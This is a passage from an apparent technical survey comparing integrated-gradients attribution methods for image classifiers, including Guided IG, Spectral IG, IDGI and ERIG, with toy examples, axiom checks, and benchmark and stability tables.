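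In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) try to compute the average without sampling, because users can rarely run enough samples to approximate it well. The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of weight matrices and gates, where each gate is 1 if its unit is active and 0 if not. Only the gates change with the input. For a single unit with weights w and no bias, the expected gate under Gaussian noise is the probability that a standard normal variable is below w·x/(σ‖w‖), which software can evaluate directly. In the example with max(0, x), this gives the values 0.48 and 0.52 without sampling error.

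SmoothDiff breaks the expected gradient into parts across the network and smooths only the non-linear operations. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated, but the gates in successive layers all depend on the same noisy input. Multiplying separately averaged layers therefore only approximates SmoothGrad's expected map, and taking more samples cannot remove the error. Hill and colleagues report good speed and map quality in their benchmarks.

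*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) describes a related method, Semantic Pullbacks, which uses a formula to replace hard gates with soft ones. This avoids repeated noisy evaluations. Users can combine it with SmoothGrad or FusionGrad, but they then need the extra computation for sampling.

A simpler substitute is to compute one map and blur it across the picture. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared this with SmoothGrad on grids of several images, where a good map should concentrate its scores on the image of the class in question. Blurring IG maps located the right image significantly better than averaging them over noise. The same was true for gradients multiplied by the input, except on a ResNet-18, where blurring gave no improvement. Blurring adds no gradient evaluations, but it spreads scores into neighbouring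 images, which lowered the results on a second grid test. It also requires features with a spatial arrangement, so unlike SmoothGrad it has no obvious equivalent for tabular data.

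## Choosing the integration path to avoid noise (Guided Integrated Gradients)

SmoothGrad reduces noise by averaging many maps, but it is also possible to collect less noise along the integration path. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) traced part of the speckle in IG maps to the straight line between baseline and input, and replaced it with a path that adapts to the model. Guided IG takes as many gradient evaluations as IG for the same number of steps, and its maps usually look cleaner.

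### How noise builds up on a straight line

As IG moves along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x, the output changes at the rate Σ gᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where gᵢ is the partial derivative of the output with respect to feature i at the current point. On one photograph that Kapishnikov and colleagues plotted, this rate was close to zero over the last 70% of the line (from α = 0.3 onwards). The gradient stayed large, however, and they found its norm to be about ten times that of its component along the path.

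Both can be true at once because large terms cancel in the sum. If two background pixels contribute +5 and −5, the output does not change, but IG adds 5 to one score and subtracts 5 from the other. The researchers found that gradients at different points on the line are correlated, so instead of these contributions averaging out, the same irrelevant pixels gain or lose score over a long stretch.

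They also found that the network scored some images very close to the line much higher or much lower than the images on it, which implies steep gradients nearby. The abstract published by Google Research calls the cause "adversarial examples" along the path.

An ideal path would minimise the total size of all contributions,

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |(∂f/∂γᵢ)(dγᵢ/dα)| dα.

This total is at least |f(x) − f(b)|, and equals it when no contributions cancel. Finding the best path would require knowing the gradient everywhere, so Guided IG uses a greedy rule based only on the current point.

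### The algorithm

The user chooses a number of steps K and a fraction of features to move at a time. Kapishnikov and colleagues use 200 steps and 10%. Starting from the baseline, each step does the following:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Among the features that have not yet reached their values in the input, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move the selected features towards their final values until the remaining distance to the input, summed over all features, has fallen by 1/K of the original distance.
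4. Add to each moved feature's score its gradient times the distance it moved.

If the selected features reach their final values before the step is complete, the algorithm selects the next 10% and finishes the step with the same gradient. If all pixels in the input are equally far from the baseline, the first 10% selected account for 10% of the total distance. A step of 1/200 of the total distance then moves each of them 5% of the way to its final value.

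Features with large gradients therefore change only after the rest of the image is in place. Each feature moves only toward its final value, but the path can bend far from the straight line. With n features, it can be up to √n times as long as the line, or 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour image. The intermediate images can look odd, with some pixels fully revealed beside others that are still black.

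Anchors limit how far the path strays from the straight line. The user places A evenly spaced anchors on this line and runs Guided IG separately on each of the A + 1 segments, so the path must return to the line at every anchor. As A increases, the path approaches the straight line used by ordinary IG.

### A two-feature example

For f = x₁ + 3x₁(1 − x₁)x₂, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). Between these points, the second feature affects the output only when x₁ is strictly between 0 and 1, so it has no effect at the baseline or the input. The straight line from baseline to input passes through all of these intermediate values of x₁.

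On the straight line, both features equal α. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 3α(1 − α), which integrates to ½. IG therefore gives each feature ½.

At the baseline, the derivative is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so Guided IG moves x₂ first. The derivative for x₂ stays at 0 while x₁ remains at 0, so x₂ reaches its final value with a score of 0. Then x₁ moves from 0 to 1, and its score equals the whole change in output.

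| Path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Guided path | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scores differ because the features interact. By Green's theorem, the score of x₁ on the upper path minus its score on the lower path is the integral of ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the area between the two paths. In this example the mixed derivative is 3(1 − 2x₁), and its integral over the triangle between the guided path and the diagonal is ½, which is the amount of attribution that moved from x₂ to x₁. In a model without interactions, all paths with the same endpoints give the same map.

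In this example, the guided path removes the spurious score but does not minimise the total size of the contributions, which is the quantity that motivated the greedy rule. The total is about 1.50 on the straight line and about 1.67 on the guided path, because moving x₂ first makes the later gradients of x₁ steeper. Moving x₁ first would have given the same scores as the guided path with a total of 1.

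### Which axioms survive

Like every path method, Guided IG satisfies completeness and both sensitivity axioms. It also satisfies implementation invariance because it selects its path using only gradients, which are the same for two networks that compute the same function.

Sources disagree about whether Guided IG preserves symmetry. Sarpong and Commey state that it does not, because the path depends on the gradients, but they also describe the path as following the steepest derivatives, when it follows the shallowest. The proof by Kapishnikov and colleagues that it does is more convincing. If swapping two features never changes the output and the two have equal values, their derivatives are equal, so the rule selects both or neither. If they start equal, they therefore stay equal along the whole path and get equal scores. This is consistent with the straight line being the only single path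 that preserves symmetry, because Guided IG chooses a new path for each function.

Guided IG does not satisfy linearity. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), symmetry gives each feature a score of ½. For the function x₂ alone, the scores are (0, 1). If linearity held, the scores for the sum, x₁x₂ + x₂, would be (½, 1½). But in the sum, x₂ has the larger derivative at the baseline, so Guided IG moves x₁ first, while its derivative is zero, and returns (0, 2). Adding a term that does not contain x₁ has reduced the score of x₁ from ½ to 0. Similarly, the Guided IG map of an ensemble that averages several networks may differ from the average of their maps.

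### The batching problem

IG fixes all K points on the line before computing any gradients, so a graphics processor can evaluate them in one batch if memory allows. In Guided IG, each point depends on the gradient at the previous one, so the 200 evaluations have to run one after another. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that users can still process several images in parallel.

Anchors let a processor compute parts of a single map in parallel. The endpoints of every segment lie on the straight line and are known in advance, so the segments do not depend on one another. With 20 anchors and about 10 steps per segment, a processor could compute all 21 segments together in about 10 rounds instead of about 200.

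Equal numbers of steps do not guarantee equal accuracy, however, because the sum has to approximate an integral over a longer path.

### Cleaner by which measure?

Kapishnikov and colleagues scored the maps in two ways. The first measures how well the attribution scores predict which pixels lie inside regions that people had marked, where chance performance is 0.5. The second, the Softmax Information Curve (SIC), is an insertion test based on the network's confidence. Higher scores are better on both.

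| Test | IG | Guided IG, no anchors | 20 anchors | 40 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations, ImageNet | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 | 0.690 |
| Human annotations, Open Images | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| Human annotations, retina scans | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| SIC, ImageNet | 0.499 | 0.516 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| SIC, Open Images | 0.694 | 0.634 | 0.701 | 0.734 |

The ImageNet rows are for an Inception network. For photographs, the unanchored path agrees best with the human annotations, but anchored paths do better on SIC, which tests the model itself. On Open Images, the unanchored path scores below IG on SIC. Agreement with an outline of the object is a poor guide to faithfulness when the network also uses the background. On the 165 retina scans, unanchored Guided IG did worse than a simple edge detector, which scored 0.643. The researchers suggest 20 anchors as a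 default.

Averaging IG over noisy inputs scored 0.773 on the ImageNet annotations, better than Guided IG alone, but required many more gradient evaluations. On the retina scans, the same averaging lowered IG's score from 0.833 to 0.637, perhaps because it blurred small lesions.

In a further test, the researchers computed attributions around closed loops, from an image to one random point, then to a second, and back to the image, and added up the three maps. The average over all possible loops is zero for every feature, because each loop cancels against its reverse. Over 10,000 loops, Guided IG's mean squared deviation from zero was about 19%, 24% and 28% of IG's on three networks. The test favours methods whose individual contributions are small, which is what Guided IG aims for, so the result is weak evidence of faithfulness.

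These tests support the claim in the paper's subtitle that the method removes noise. They do not measure stability, because none of them compares the maps before and after a small change to the input.

### Paths fixed before any gradient: blurring and singular values

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) introduced Blur IG, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and sharpens it in steps. At each step, a pixel's contribution is its gradient times the change in its value between two levels of blur. The most blurred image is the baseline, so the blur has to be strong enough to remove all information. The scores add up to the difference in output between the sharp image and the baseline. Each step adds one blur to the computation, and the gradients can be evaluated in one batch because the images do not depend on them. The method needs features with a spatial or temporal order.

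Spectral IG also adds coarse structure before detail. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, treat each colour channel of the difference Δ = x − b as a matrix and factor it by singular value decomposition:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each term is a pattern made from one column profile and one row profile, and σᵢ is its strength. The path introduces the strongest patterns first. Pattern i starts to appear at α = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁) and reaches full strength after α increases by ω. When ω = 1, all patterns grow together and the path is the straight line. When ω is near 0, they appear in strict order of strength. The researchers use ω = 0.4.

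One decomposition per channel takes little compute compared with 200 gradient evaluations. On an Nvidia B200 processor, a map took 1.21 seconds, compared with 1.05 for IG, an increase of 16%. Both methods processed one input at a time, so the comparison leaves out the speed they could gain from batching.

Their main faithfulness score subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so higher is better. The results for a ResNet-18 were:

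| Method | ImageNet | Pet breeds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.263 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.382 | 0.019 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.359 | 0.174 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.521 | 0.253 |

Spectral IG also had the best score on all three datasets with the other two networks, VGG16 and InceptionV3. Guided IG scored better than IG on ImageNet but not on the pet photographs.

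A smaller test on 500 ImageNet pictures suggests that much of the improvement can come from the baseline. Replacing IG's black baseline with a blurred copy of the input raised its score from 0.156 to 0.304 on the same straight path. Spectral IG scored 0.345 with the black baseline and 0.314 with the blurred one. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the choice of baseline, since its score varied least across three baselines. However, the faithfulness score can stay constant while the map changes, and varying the baseline does not test robustness to small changes in the input.

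They also claim that Spectral IG keeps all of IG's axiomatic guarantees. Their proof covers rotations and reflections of the whole image, but the original symmetry axiom concerns any two interchangeable features, and Spectral IG can violate it. One example is a 2 × 2 image with three white pixels and a black one in the bottom right corner, a black baseline, and a model that multiplies the two top pixels. These two pixels are interchangeable and have equal values, but the strongest pattern takes the left one to 1.17 and the right one to only 0.72 before the second pattern corrects them. With ω = 0.4, Spectral IG gives them scores of 0.28 and 0.72, while IG gives each 0.5.

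### Paths that lower the network's confidence

Guided IG avoids steep gradients, while *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) does the opposite. It takes a reference image from another class and changes the input in small steps so that the input's penultimate-layer activations approach those of the reference. Each step follows the gradient of the distance between the two sets of activations. The sequence of altered images is the path, and the last one is the baseline.

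A toy example for IG² is the function f = max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so IG gives x₂ an attribution of zero. But lowering x₁ alone to 0 would only reduce the output from 3 to 2, because x₂ − 1 would then be the larger term. The IG² path lowers both features, and both get a nonzero attribution.

Each step needs one gradient to choose the direction and another to compute the scores, so K steps take about 2K gradient evaluations. The steps that build the path must run in sequence. Completeness holds relative to the new baseline. Implementation invariance is weaker than before, because two networks with identical outputs can have different penultimate layers and therefore different paths.

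On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge report that IG² scored 0.805 for agreement with annotated objects, compared with 0.599 for Guided IG and 0.536 for IG. Kim and colleagues' comparison was much less favourable to IG², as the table above shows, and on flowers IG² fell far below IG. The choice of reference images may explain part of this difference. Zhuo and Ge's benchmarks measure faithfulness and agreement with annotations or Shapley values, but not how much the map changes when the input does.

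Self-Guided IG, described by Henry, Ruget and colleagues in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, uses neither a baseline nor a reference. At each step, it adds a random pattern of positive and negative changes to one copy of the image, subtracts the same pattern from another, and compares the network's confidence in the two results. It then moves the image in the direction that lowers confidence, and repeats this until confidence is below 1%. Each step takes one gradient evaluation and two additional forward passes, and the number of steps varies. The final map is an average over seven paths, which can run in parallel.

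The scores are not an ordinary path integral. If xₖ is the image after step k and gₖ its gradient, the map is

Σₖ gₖ × (f(xₖ₋₁) − f(xₖ)) / Σᵢ gₖ,ᵢ.

The scaling makes the scores add up to the total drop in confidence, regardless of how far each pixel moved. The scores become unstable when positive and negative gradients nearly cancel. For example, with gradients of 1 and −0.9 and a drop of 0.1, the scores are 1 and −0.9. If the second gradient changes by 10%, to −0.99, the scores become 10 and −9.9, about ten times as large.

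The reported results are mixed. On SIC, Self-Guided IG scored 0.60 with a ResNet-50, against 0.58 for Guided IG and 0.53 for IG, but with a vision transformer, IG led by 0.76 to 0.75. On lung scans, the highest-scored pixel fell inside the region radiologists had marked in 94% of cases for IG and 58% for Self-Guided IG.

Henry and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of their maps by computing the standard error over many random paths for the same image, which shows how much the map depends on the random draws. In another experiment, they retrain a classifier on the low-confidence images and find that its predictions are more robust to noise and attacks. Neither experiment tests whether the attribution map remains stable when the input changes.

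### Paths through realistic images

Many of the intermediate images on these paths look unlike anything in the training data. One remedy is to use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a short code and whose decoder turns codes back into images. Changing the code gradually tends to produce a sequence of plausible images. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) follows the shortest path between two images on the curved surface that the decoder defines. It produced less noisy maps than IG in its own experiments, but in Kim and colleagues' comparison its faithfulness scores were almost the same as IG's. Autoencoders also have trouble reproducing completely black or white images, which complicates the choice of baseline.

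Kim, Lim and colleagues, who also developed Spectral IG, combined this idea with the guided path in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (2026). They point out that Guided IG's steps in pixel space lead away from realistic images, so their method constructs the path in the code space of a pretrained autoencoder. This requires an autoencoder suited to the type of data, plus the computation to decode the points on the path. The method addresses unreliability caused by noisy gradients and unrealistic intermediate images, which is a different problem from a map that changes when the input is slightly altered.

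In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a generative flow, a network trained to turn random noise gradually into realistic images. To explain an image, they run the flow backwards to find the noise it would have come from, then forwards again, taking the classifier's gradient at K points along the way. The method requires training the flow network first, then running it repeatedly in both directions for each image, in addition to K gradient evaluations. The sum of the scores differed from the change in output by 19% with 10 steps, 5% with 50 and 1.3% with 200.

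Zhang and colleagues tested stability across training runs by training the flow with three random seeds and comparing the maps for the same images. With a standard flow, the rank correlation between maps was 0.66. A second round of training, which makes the paths straighter, raised it to 0.88. IG doesn't vary in this way because its path doesn't involve a trained network. They also prove that the error in the scores is at most proportional to the error in the flow. Like the seed comparison, this bound applies to a fixed input.

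In the ideal case, each image's path is a straight line, and the method reduces to IG with a baseline chosen for that image. To test how much the learned path contributes, the researchers ran IG between the same two endpoints. Faithfulness was comparable, with IG slightly better on deletion and the flow slightly better on insertion. As with the blurred baseline, the starting point seems to matter at least as much as the path.

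### Does less noise mean more stability?

A noisy map has scores on irrelevant pixels, and an unstable one changes when the input barely changes. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* describes noisy maps and vulnerability to attacks as separate problems of IG. A path that reduces noise can make IG more vulnerable to attacks if small input changes also alter the path.

Guided IG can react in this way even on the smooth function f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0). At the input (1, 1.01), both derivatives are zero at the start, so both features begin to move, and x₂ gets slightly ahead because it has further to go. The derivative with respect to x₂ equals x₁, which is now the smaller value, so the rule keeps moving x₂ until it reaches 1.01. Then x₁ moves, and nearly all of the change in output is attributed to it. At the input (1.01, 1), x₁ finishes first and nearly all of the change is attributed to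 x₂.

| Method | Scores at (1, 1.01) | Scores at (1.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.505, 0.505 | 0.505, 0.505 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 1.01, 0 | 0, 1.01 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.53, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.53 |

The figures are for very small steps. The output is 1.01 at both inputs, and each feature value differs by only 0.01 between them, yet the guided path without anchors moves all the attribution from one feature to the other. Making the two inputs more alike does not shrink this jump, because symmetry guarantees equal scores only when the two feature values are exactly equal. Anchors reduce the jump to about 0.05 because the path can deviate only within one short segment.

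On an image with 150,000 input values, the effects of many such switches could average out, or an early switch could trigger others. The example shows only that a cleaner map need not be more stable, and experiments are needed to measure how often the problem occurs. A failed gradient-based attack would be weak evidence of stability, because a rule based on ranking provides little useful gradient information.

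Paths that do not depend on the gradients avoid this kind of switch. Blur IG blurs any change to the input along with the image, and a blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels reduces independent noise in each pixel to about 6% of its original level. The blur would weaken a smooth, deliberate perturbation much less, and the noise returns in full near the unblurred end of the path. Spectral IG treats patterns of nearly equal strength almost equally, so its path should also shift gradually as long as ω is not close to zero. In IG² and the generative-flow method, the baseline also changes with the input, unlike a fixed black image, which adds another source of change.

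These effects depend on how strongly features interact in the model. In the example, the jump of about 1 is the mixed second derivative, which is 1 everywhere, times the area between the two guided paths. For f = 0.1x₁x₂, the same switch would move a tenth as much credit.

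## Reweighting gradients along a fixed path (Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients)

Guided IG moves the path away from steep gradients. Another option is to leave the path where it is and change how the features share the credit for each step. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, write IG and its relatives in one form. If g is the gradient at step k and δfₖ is the change in output over that step, the score of feature i is

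φᵢ = Σₖ wᵢ(g) × δfₖ, with Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

The weight wᵢ is feature i's share of the output change in a step. In IG it is gᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) divided by the sum of these products over all features, and it can be negative or far above 1. If three features contribute 5, −5 and 0.1 to a step, the output changes by only 0.1, and the shares are 50, −50 and 1. Large contributions that cancel like this are the noise that Guided IG is designed to avoid. If the shares were between 0 and 1, the absolute values of the scores from this step could not add up to more than 0.1, whatever the gradients are.

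### Squared gradients (IDGI)

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, obtain such shares by splitting each step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. For a small step, the perpendicular part leaves the output unchanged. IG multiplies the gradient and the step feature by feature, however, so this part still adds positive and negative scores that cancel only in the sum. Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) drops it. What remains is a move of length δf/‖g‖ in the direction g/‖g‖, and multiplying that move by the gradient, feature by feature, gives the share

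wᵢ = gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ².

If the features in the example move equally far, their gradients are in the ratio 5 : −5 : 0.1. IDGI then gives the first two features about 0.05 each and the third 0.00002. This shrinks the noise to a hundredth of its former size, but the two cancelling features still rank first, and by a larger ratio than before. IDGI therefore helps mainly where the output is flat along the path, because every δf there is close to zero and steep gradients add almost nothing to the map.

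Yang and colleagues show that IDGI satisfies completeness and can inherit every other axiom except linearity from the path method it modifies. For sensitivity (a), their argument also requires the output to rise or fall steadily along the path.

IDGI also ignores how far each feature moved, a problem the listed axioms do not rule out. For f = x₁ + x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), IG gives the scores (1, 0) and IDGI gives (½, ½), although the second feature never changed. This can be an advantage on photographs, because IG with a black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero. On tabular data, it makes the attribution map depend on the units. If a change of unit makes a feature's values ten times larger, its gradient becomes ten times smaller and its squared gradient a hundred times smaller, while its IG score stays the same.

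Yang and colleagues tested IDGI on 11 ImageNet classifiers with 200 steps. It improved IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on every faithfulness and localisation measure, for example raising IG's insertion score on InceptionV3 from 0.348 to 0.478. In *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) repeated much of this work on ten classifiers and confirmed most of it. The exceptions were all networks with residual connections (shortcuts that skip layers). IDGI slightly lowered Blur IG's insertion score on three networks, for example from 0.430 to 0.423 on ResNet101V2, and it lowered IG's Softmax Information Curve score on ResNet152V2 from 0.260 to 0.240. Singhi and Kumari could not identify a mechanism.

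They also found that IDGI needs more steps than IG. Going from 32 to 128 steps on DenseNet121 raised IDGI's insertion score from 0.290 to 0.374, but IG's only from 0.124 to 0.127. IDGI divides each step's change in output among the input features according to the gradient at the start of the step, which is a poor guide if the output jumps within the step.

The usual completeness check cannot detect this error, because in IDGI the changes δfₖ add up to f(x) − f(b) even with a single step. Users have to compare maps at different step counts instead.

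### Deriving the softmax from entropy

IDGI concentrates credit on the largest gradients, which are often the least reliable ones. Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), the method of Myana and colleagues, uses shares that are as even as possible while still favouring the features to which the output is sensitive. Their measure of evenness is the entropy −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ, which is largest when all shares are equal. Their measure of sensitivity is gᵢ², because random changes of variance v in feature i alone change the output with a variance of about gᵢ²v. At each point on the path, they solve

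maximise −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢ = 1 and Σ wᵢgᵢ² ≥ γ.

With Lagrange multipliers α and λ for the two constraints, setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives

ln wᵢ = α − 1 + λgᵢ².

Each share is therefore proportional to exp(λgᵢ²). Dividing by the sum and writing τ for 1/λ gives a softmax of the squared gradients:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

The temperature τ controls how even the shares are. A low temperature gives nearly all the credit to the largest gradient, and a very high one gives every feature almost the same share. If equal shares already satisfy the second constraint, λ is zero and the shares are exactly equal.

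Keeping γ constant would require a different temperature at every point, but ERIG uses one temperature for the whole path, so γ varies. Myana and colleagues also tried lowering the temperature steadily from 10¹⁰ at the baseline to 10⁻¹⁰ at the input. This worsened deletion scores by 0.20 to 0.35 on all six ImageNet models. They tested constant temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose τ = 3.

The softmax gives a positive share, exp(0)/Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ), even to a feature whose gradient is zero everywhere, so ERIG violates sensitivity (b). The same axiom rules out the uninformative map that splits f(x) − f(b) equally among all features.

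### Three features at two temperatures

Suppose the output rises by 1 over a single step in which all three features move equally far. The gradient is (2, 1, 0), so the output does not depend on the third feature. A small change to the input then swaps the first two components of the gradient, making it (1, 2, 0). The last column of the table gives the length of the resulting change in the attribution map divided by the length of the original map.

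| Method | Scores for gradient (2, 1, 0) | Scores for gradient (1, 2, 0) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 0.333, 0.667, 0 | 63% |
| IDGI | 0.800, 0.200, 0 | 0.200, 0.800, 0 | 103% |
| ERIG, τ = 1 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.047, 0.936, 0.017 | 134% |
| ERIG, τ = 100 | 0.341, 0.331, 0.328 | 0.331, 0.341, 0.328 | 2.5% |

At the low temperature, ERIG is the least stable method because the exponential exaggerates differences between gradients. At the high temperature, its map has a relative change of only 2.5%, because most of the map is an equal share of about ⅓ for each feature. The top-ranked feature still changes in every row, so the top-1 intersection is zero.

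For n features and a temperature far above all the squared gradients, exp(gᵢ²/τ) is close to 1 + gᵢ²/τ, and the shares become

wᵢ ≈ 1/n + (gᵢ² − average of gⱼ²) / (nτ).

The first term is the same for every feature, so the second alone determines the ranking. Raising τ shrinks the second term without changing the ranking, which makes the map more stable by any measure of relative length.

Whether a temperature is high depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying the output by 10 multiplies the squared gradients by 100, which changes the shares in the last row of the table to those in the row above. The shares in IG and IDGI do not change. Therefore, τ = 3 can give nearly equal shares on one model and very uneven ones on another, or on the same model if f is a raw score instead of a probability.

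### The stability bound

Let L_f be the largest length of the gradient, L_g the largest input curvature, and D = ‖x − b‖ the length of a straight path. For a small perturbation η, Myana and colleagues prove that the ERIG map changes by at most

(L_f + ½ L_g D) × ‖η‖ + (L_f² L_g D / 2τ) × ‖η‖,

apart from terms of order ‖η‖². The first term covers changes in how much the output rises at each step. The second covers changes in the shares. At a fraction t of the way along the path, the perturbation has moved the point by tη, so the gradient changes by at most L_g t‖η‖ and the vector of squared gradients by about 2L_f times that. The softmax multiplies this by at most 1/(2τ), and the output changes along the path at a rate of at most L_f D. Averaging the product over the path gives the second term. Doubling the temperature halves it and leaves the first term unchanged.

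This bound does not show that ERIG is more stable than IG. Under the same two assumptions, an IG map changes by at most the first term alone, as in the one-layer bound derived by Bhusal and colleagues. ERIG's bound is always larger than this IG bound and approaches it as τ grows.

The proof also omits an effect that matters more in practice. It bounds the length of the vector of shares by 1, but n equal shares have a length of only 1/√n, or 1/388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. When the shares are nearly equal, any change in the output is spread over all the features, so the map moves about 388 times less than the first term allows.

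For ReLU networks, L_g is infinite, so Myana and colleagues apply the theorem to a version of the network blurred with Gaussian noise. The theorem therefore does not cover the deployed network.

### Weighting positions instead of features (Path-Sampled IG)

Shrinking the scores can also make a method look less noisy than it is. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average IG over many baselines, all on the straight line between the original baseline and the input. IG from a baseline a fraction s of the way along covers only the rest of the line, so the gradient at position α counts only for baselines with s < α. The average is therefore a single weighted integral,

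(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ G(α) × ∂f/∂xᵢ dα,

where G(α) is the probability that a sampled baseline lies before α. If the baselines are spread evenly, G(α) = α, so gradients near the original baseline hardly count and those near the input count almost fully. Software can evaluate this integral directly, with the same number of gradient evaluations as IG.

Kamalov and colleagues claim that, with evenly spaced samples, the weighted scores have one third of the variance of IG scores. They model each gradient on the path as a signal plus independent random noise. The variance of the score is then proportional to the integral of the squared weight, which is 1 for IG and ∫₀¹ α² dα = ⅓ for the weighted version. They checked this by adding noise to the gradients of three functions of three variables, and measured ratios of 0.336, 0.334 and 0.339.

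The calculation is correct, but the weights shrink the scores as well as the noise. When the gradient is constant, they multiply the score by ∫₀¹ α dα = ½ and its standard deviation by 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, so the standard deviation rises by about 15% relative to the score. Doubling the scores restores their original size but makes their variance 4/3 of IG's. One of the three test functions, x₁ + x₂ + x₃, has a constant gradient, but Kamalov and colleagues report only the variances, not the scores.

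The method can help when the signal is near the input end of the path. If the gradient has a constant signal over the second half of the path and none over the first, the signal falls only to 75% of its IG value, and the signal-to-noise ratio rises by about 30%. On the photograph that Kapishnikov and colleagues plotted, however, the output changed almost entirely in the first 30% of the path. A constant signal over that stretch only would fall to 15% of its IG value, and the signal-to-noise ratio would fall to about a quarter of IG's. Real gradients at nearby points are also correlated, contrary to the noise model's assumption.

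The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the sampled baselines, rather than to f(x) − f(b). Kamalov and colleagues did not test the method on a trained network or measure how its maps respond to changes in the input.

### ERIG against the other path methods

Myana and colleagues compared ERIG with five other methods on six ImageNet models: three convolutional or mixed networks (ResNet101, EfficientNet and MobileNetV4) and three vision transformers (ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3). They had chosen ERIG's temperature after tests that included three of these models. The path methods used 200 steps from a black baseline, and SmoothGrad used 50 noisy copies. For each of 100 images, they drew 50 random perturbations that changed each input value by up to 0.1, and recorded the largest change in the attribution map. The test required about a million gradient evaluations per model for each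 path method.

They also tested SmoothGrad combined with IG, using 10 noisy copies and 20 steps per copy, again for a total of 200 evaluations. The first table gives max sensitivity, where lower is better.

| Model | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad + IG | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687 | 0.372 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.0100 | 0.000086 |
| EfficientNet | 0.346 | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.218 | 0.0040 | 0.000067 |
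| MobileNetV4 | 0.902 | 0.551 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.414 | 0.0051 | 0.00010 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468 | 0.217 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.266 | 0.0093 | 0.00030 |
| EVA-02 | 0.656 | 0.159 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.218 | 0.0053 | 0.000067 |
| DeiT3 | 0.641 | 0.175 | 0.097 | 0.038 | 0.181 | 0.0078 | 0.000039 |

The second table gives RIS for the same maps. Myana and colleagues divide the length of the change in the map by the length of the map, instead of dividing each score's change by that score, so a few scores near zero cannot inflate the result.

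| Model | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad + IG | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 88.4 | 12.5 | 102.3 | 141.1 | 18.7 | 1.07 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 17.0 | 22.6 | 12.7 | 1.27 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 30.2 | 9.9 | 24.1 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 2.20 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 20.3 | 7.1 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 15.9 | 4.95 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 21.6 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 21.3 | 13.4 | 1.60 |
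| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 49.9 | 9.6 | 40.3 | 30.5 | 13.1 | 0.76 |

Guided IG beats IG on max sensitivity on all six models, but its RIS is worse on four. Its maps change less in absolute terms mainly because they contain smaller scores. The worse RIS fits the concern that a path chosen from the gradients can switch when the input barely changes. Singhi and Kumari noticed the same weakness when Guided IG maps computed on a GPU looked starkly different from those computed on a CPU. They then compared maps before and after JPEG compression of the image, and Guided IG's changed the most of the six methods tested.

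SmoothGrad's results also depend on the measure. Combining it with IG lowers max sensitivity on all six models, but RIS on only three. On ResNet101, RIS rises from 30.3 to 141.1. This may be partly because 200 evaluations allow only 20 steps and 10 noisy copies, which leaves a large sampling error.

Blur IG, whose path does not depend on the gradients, has the second-best RIS on every model.

On ResNet101, using an Nvidia A100 processor, the average times per step were:

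| Method | Time per step | Time for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.59 ms | 0.32 s |
| IDGI | 1.89 ms | 0.38 s |
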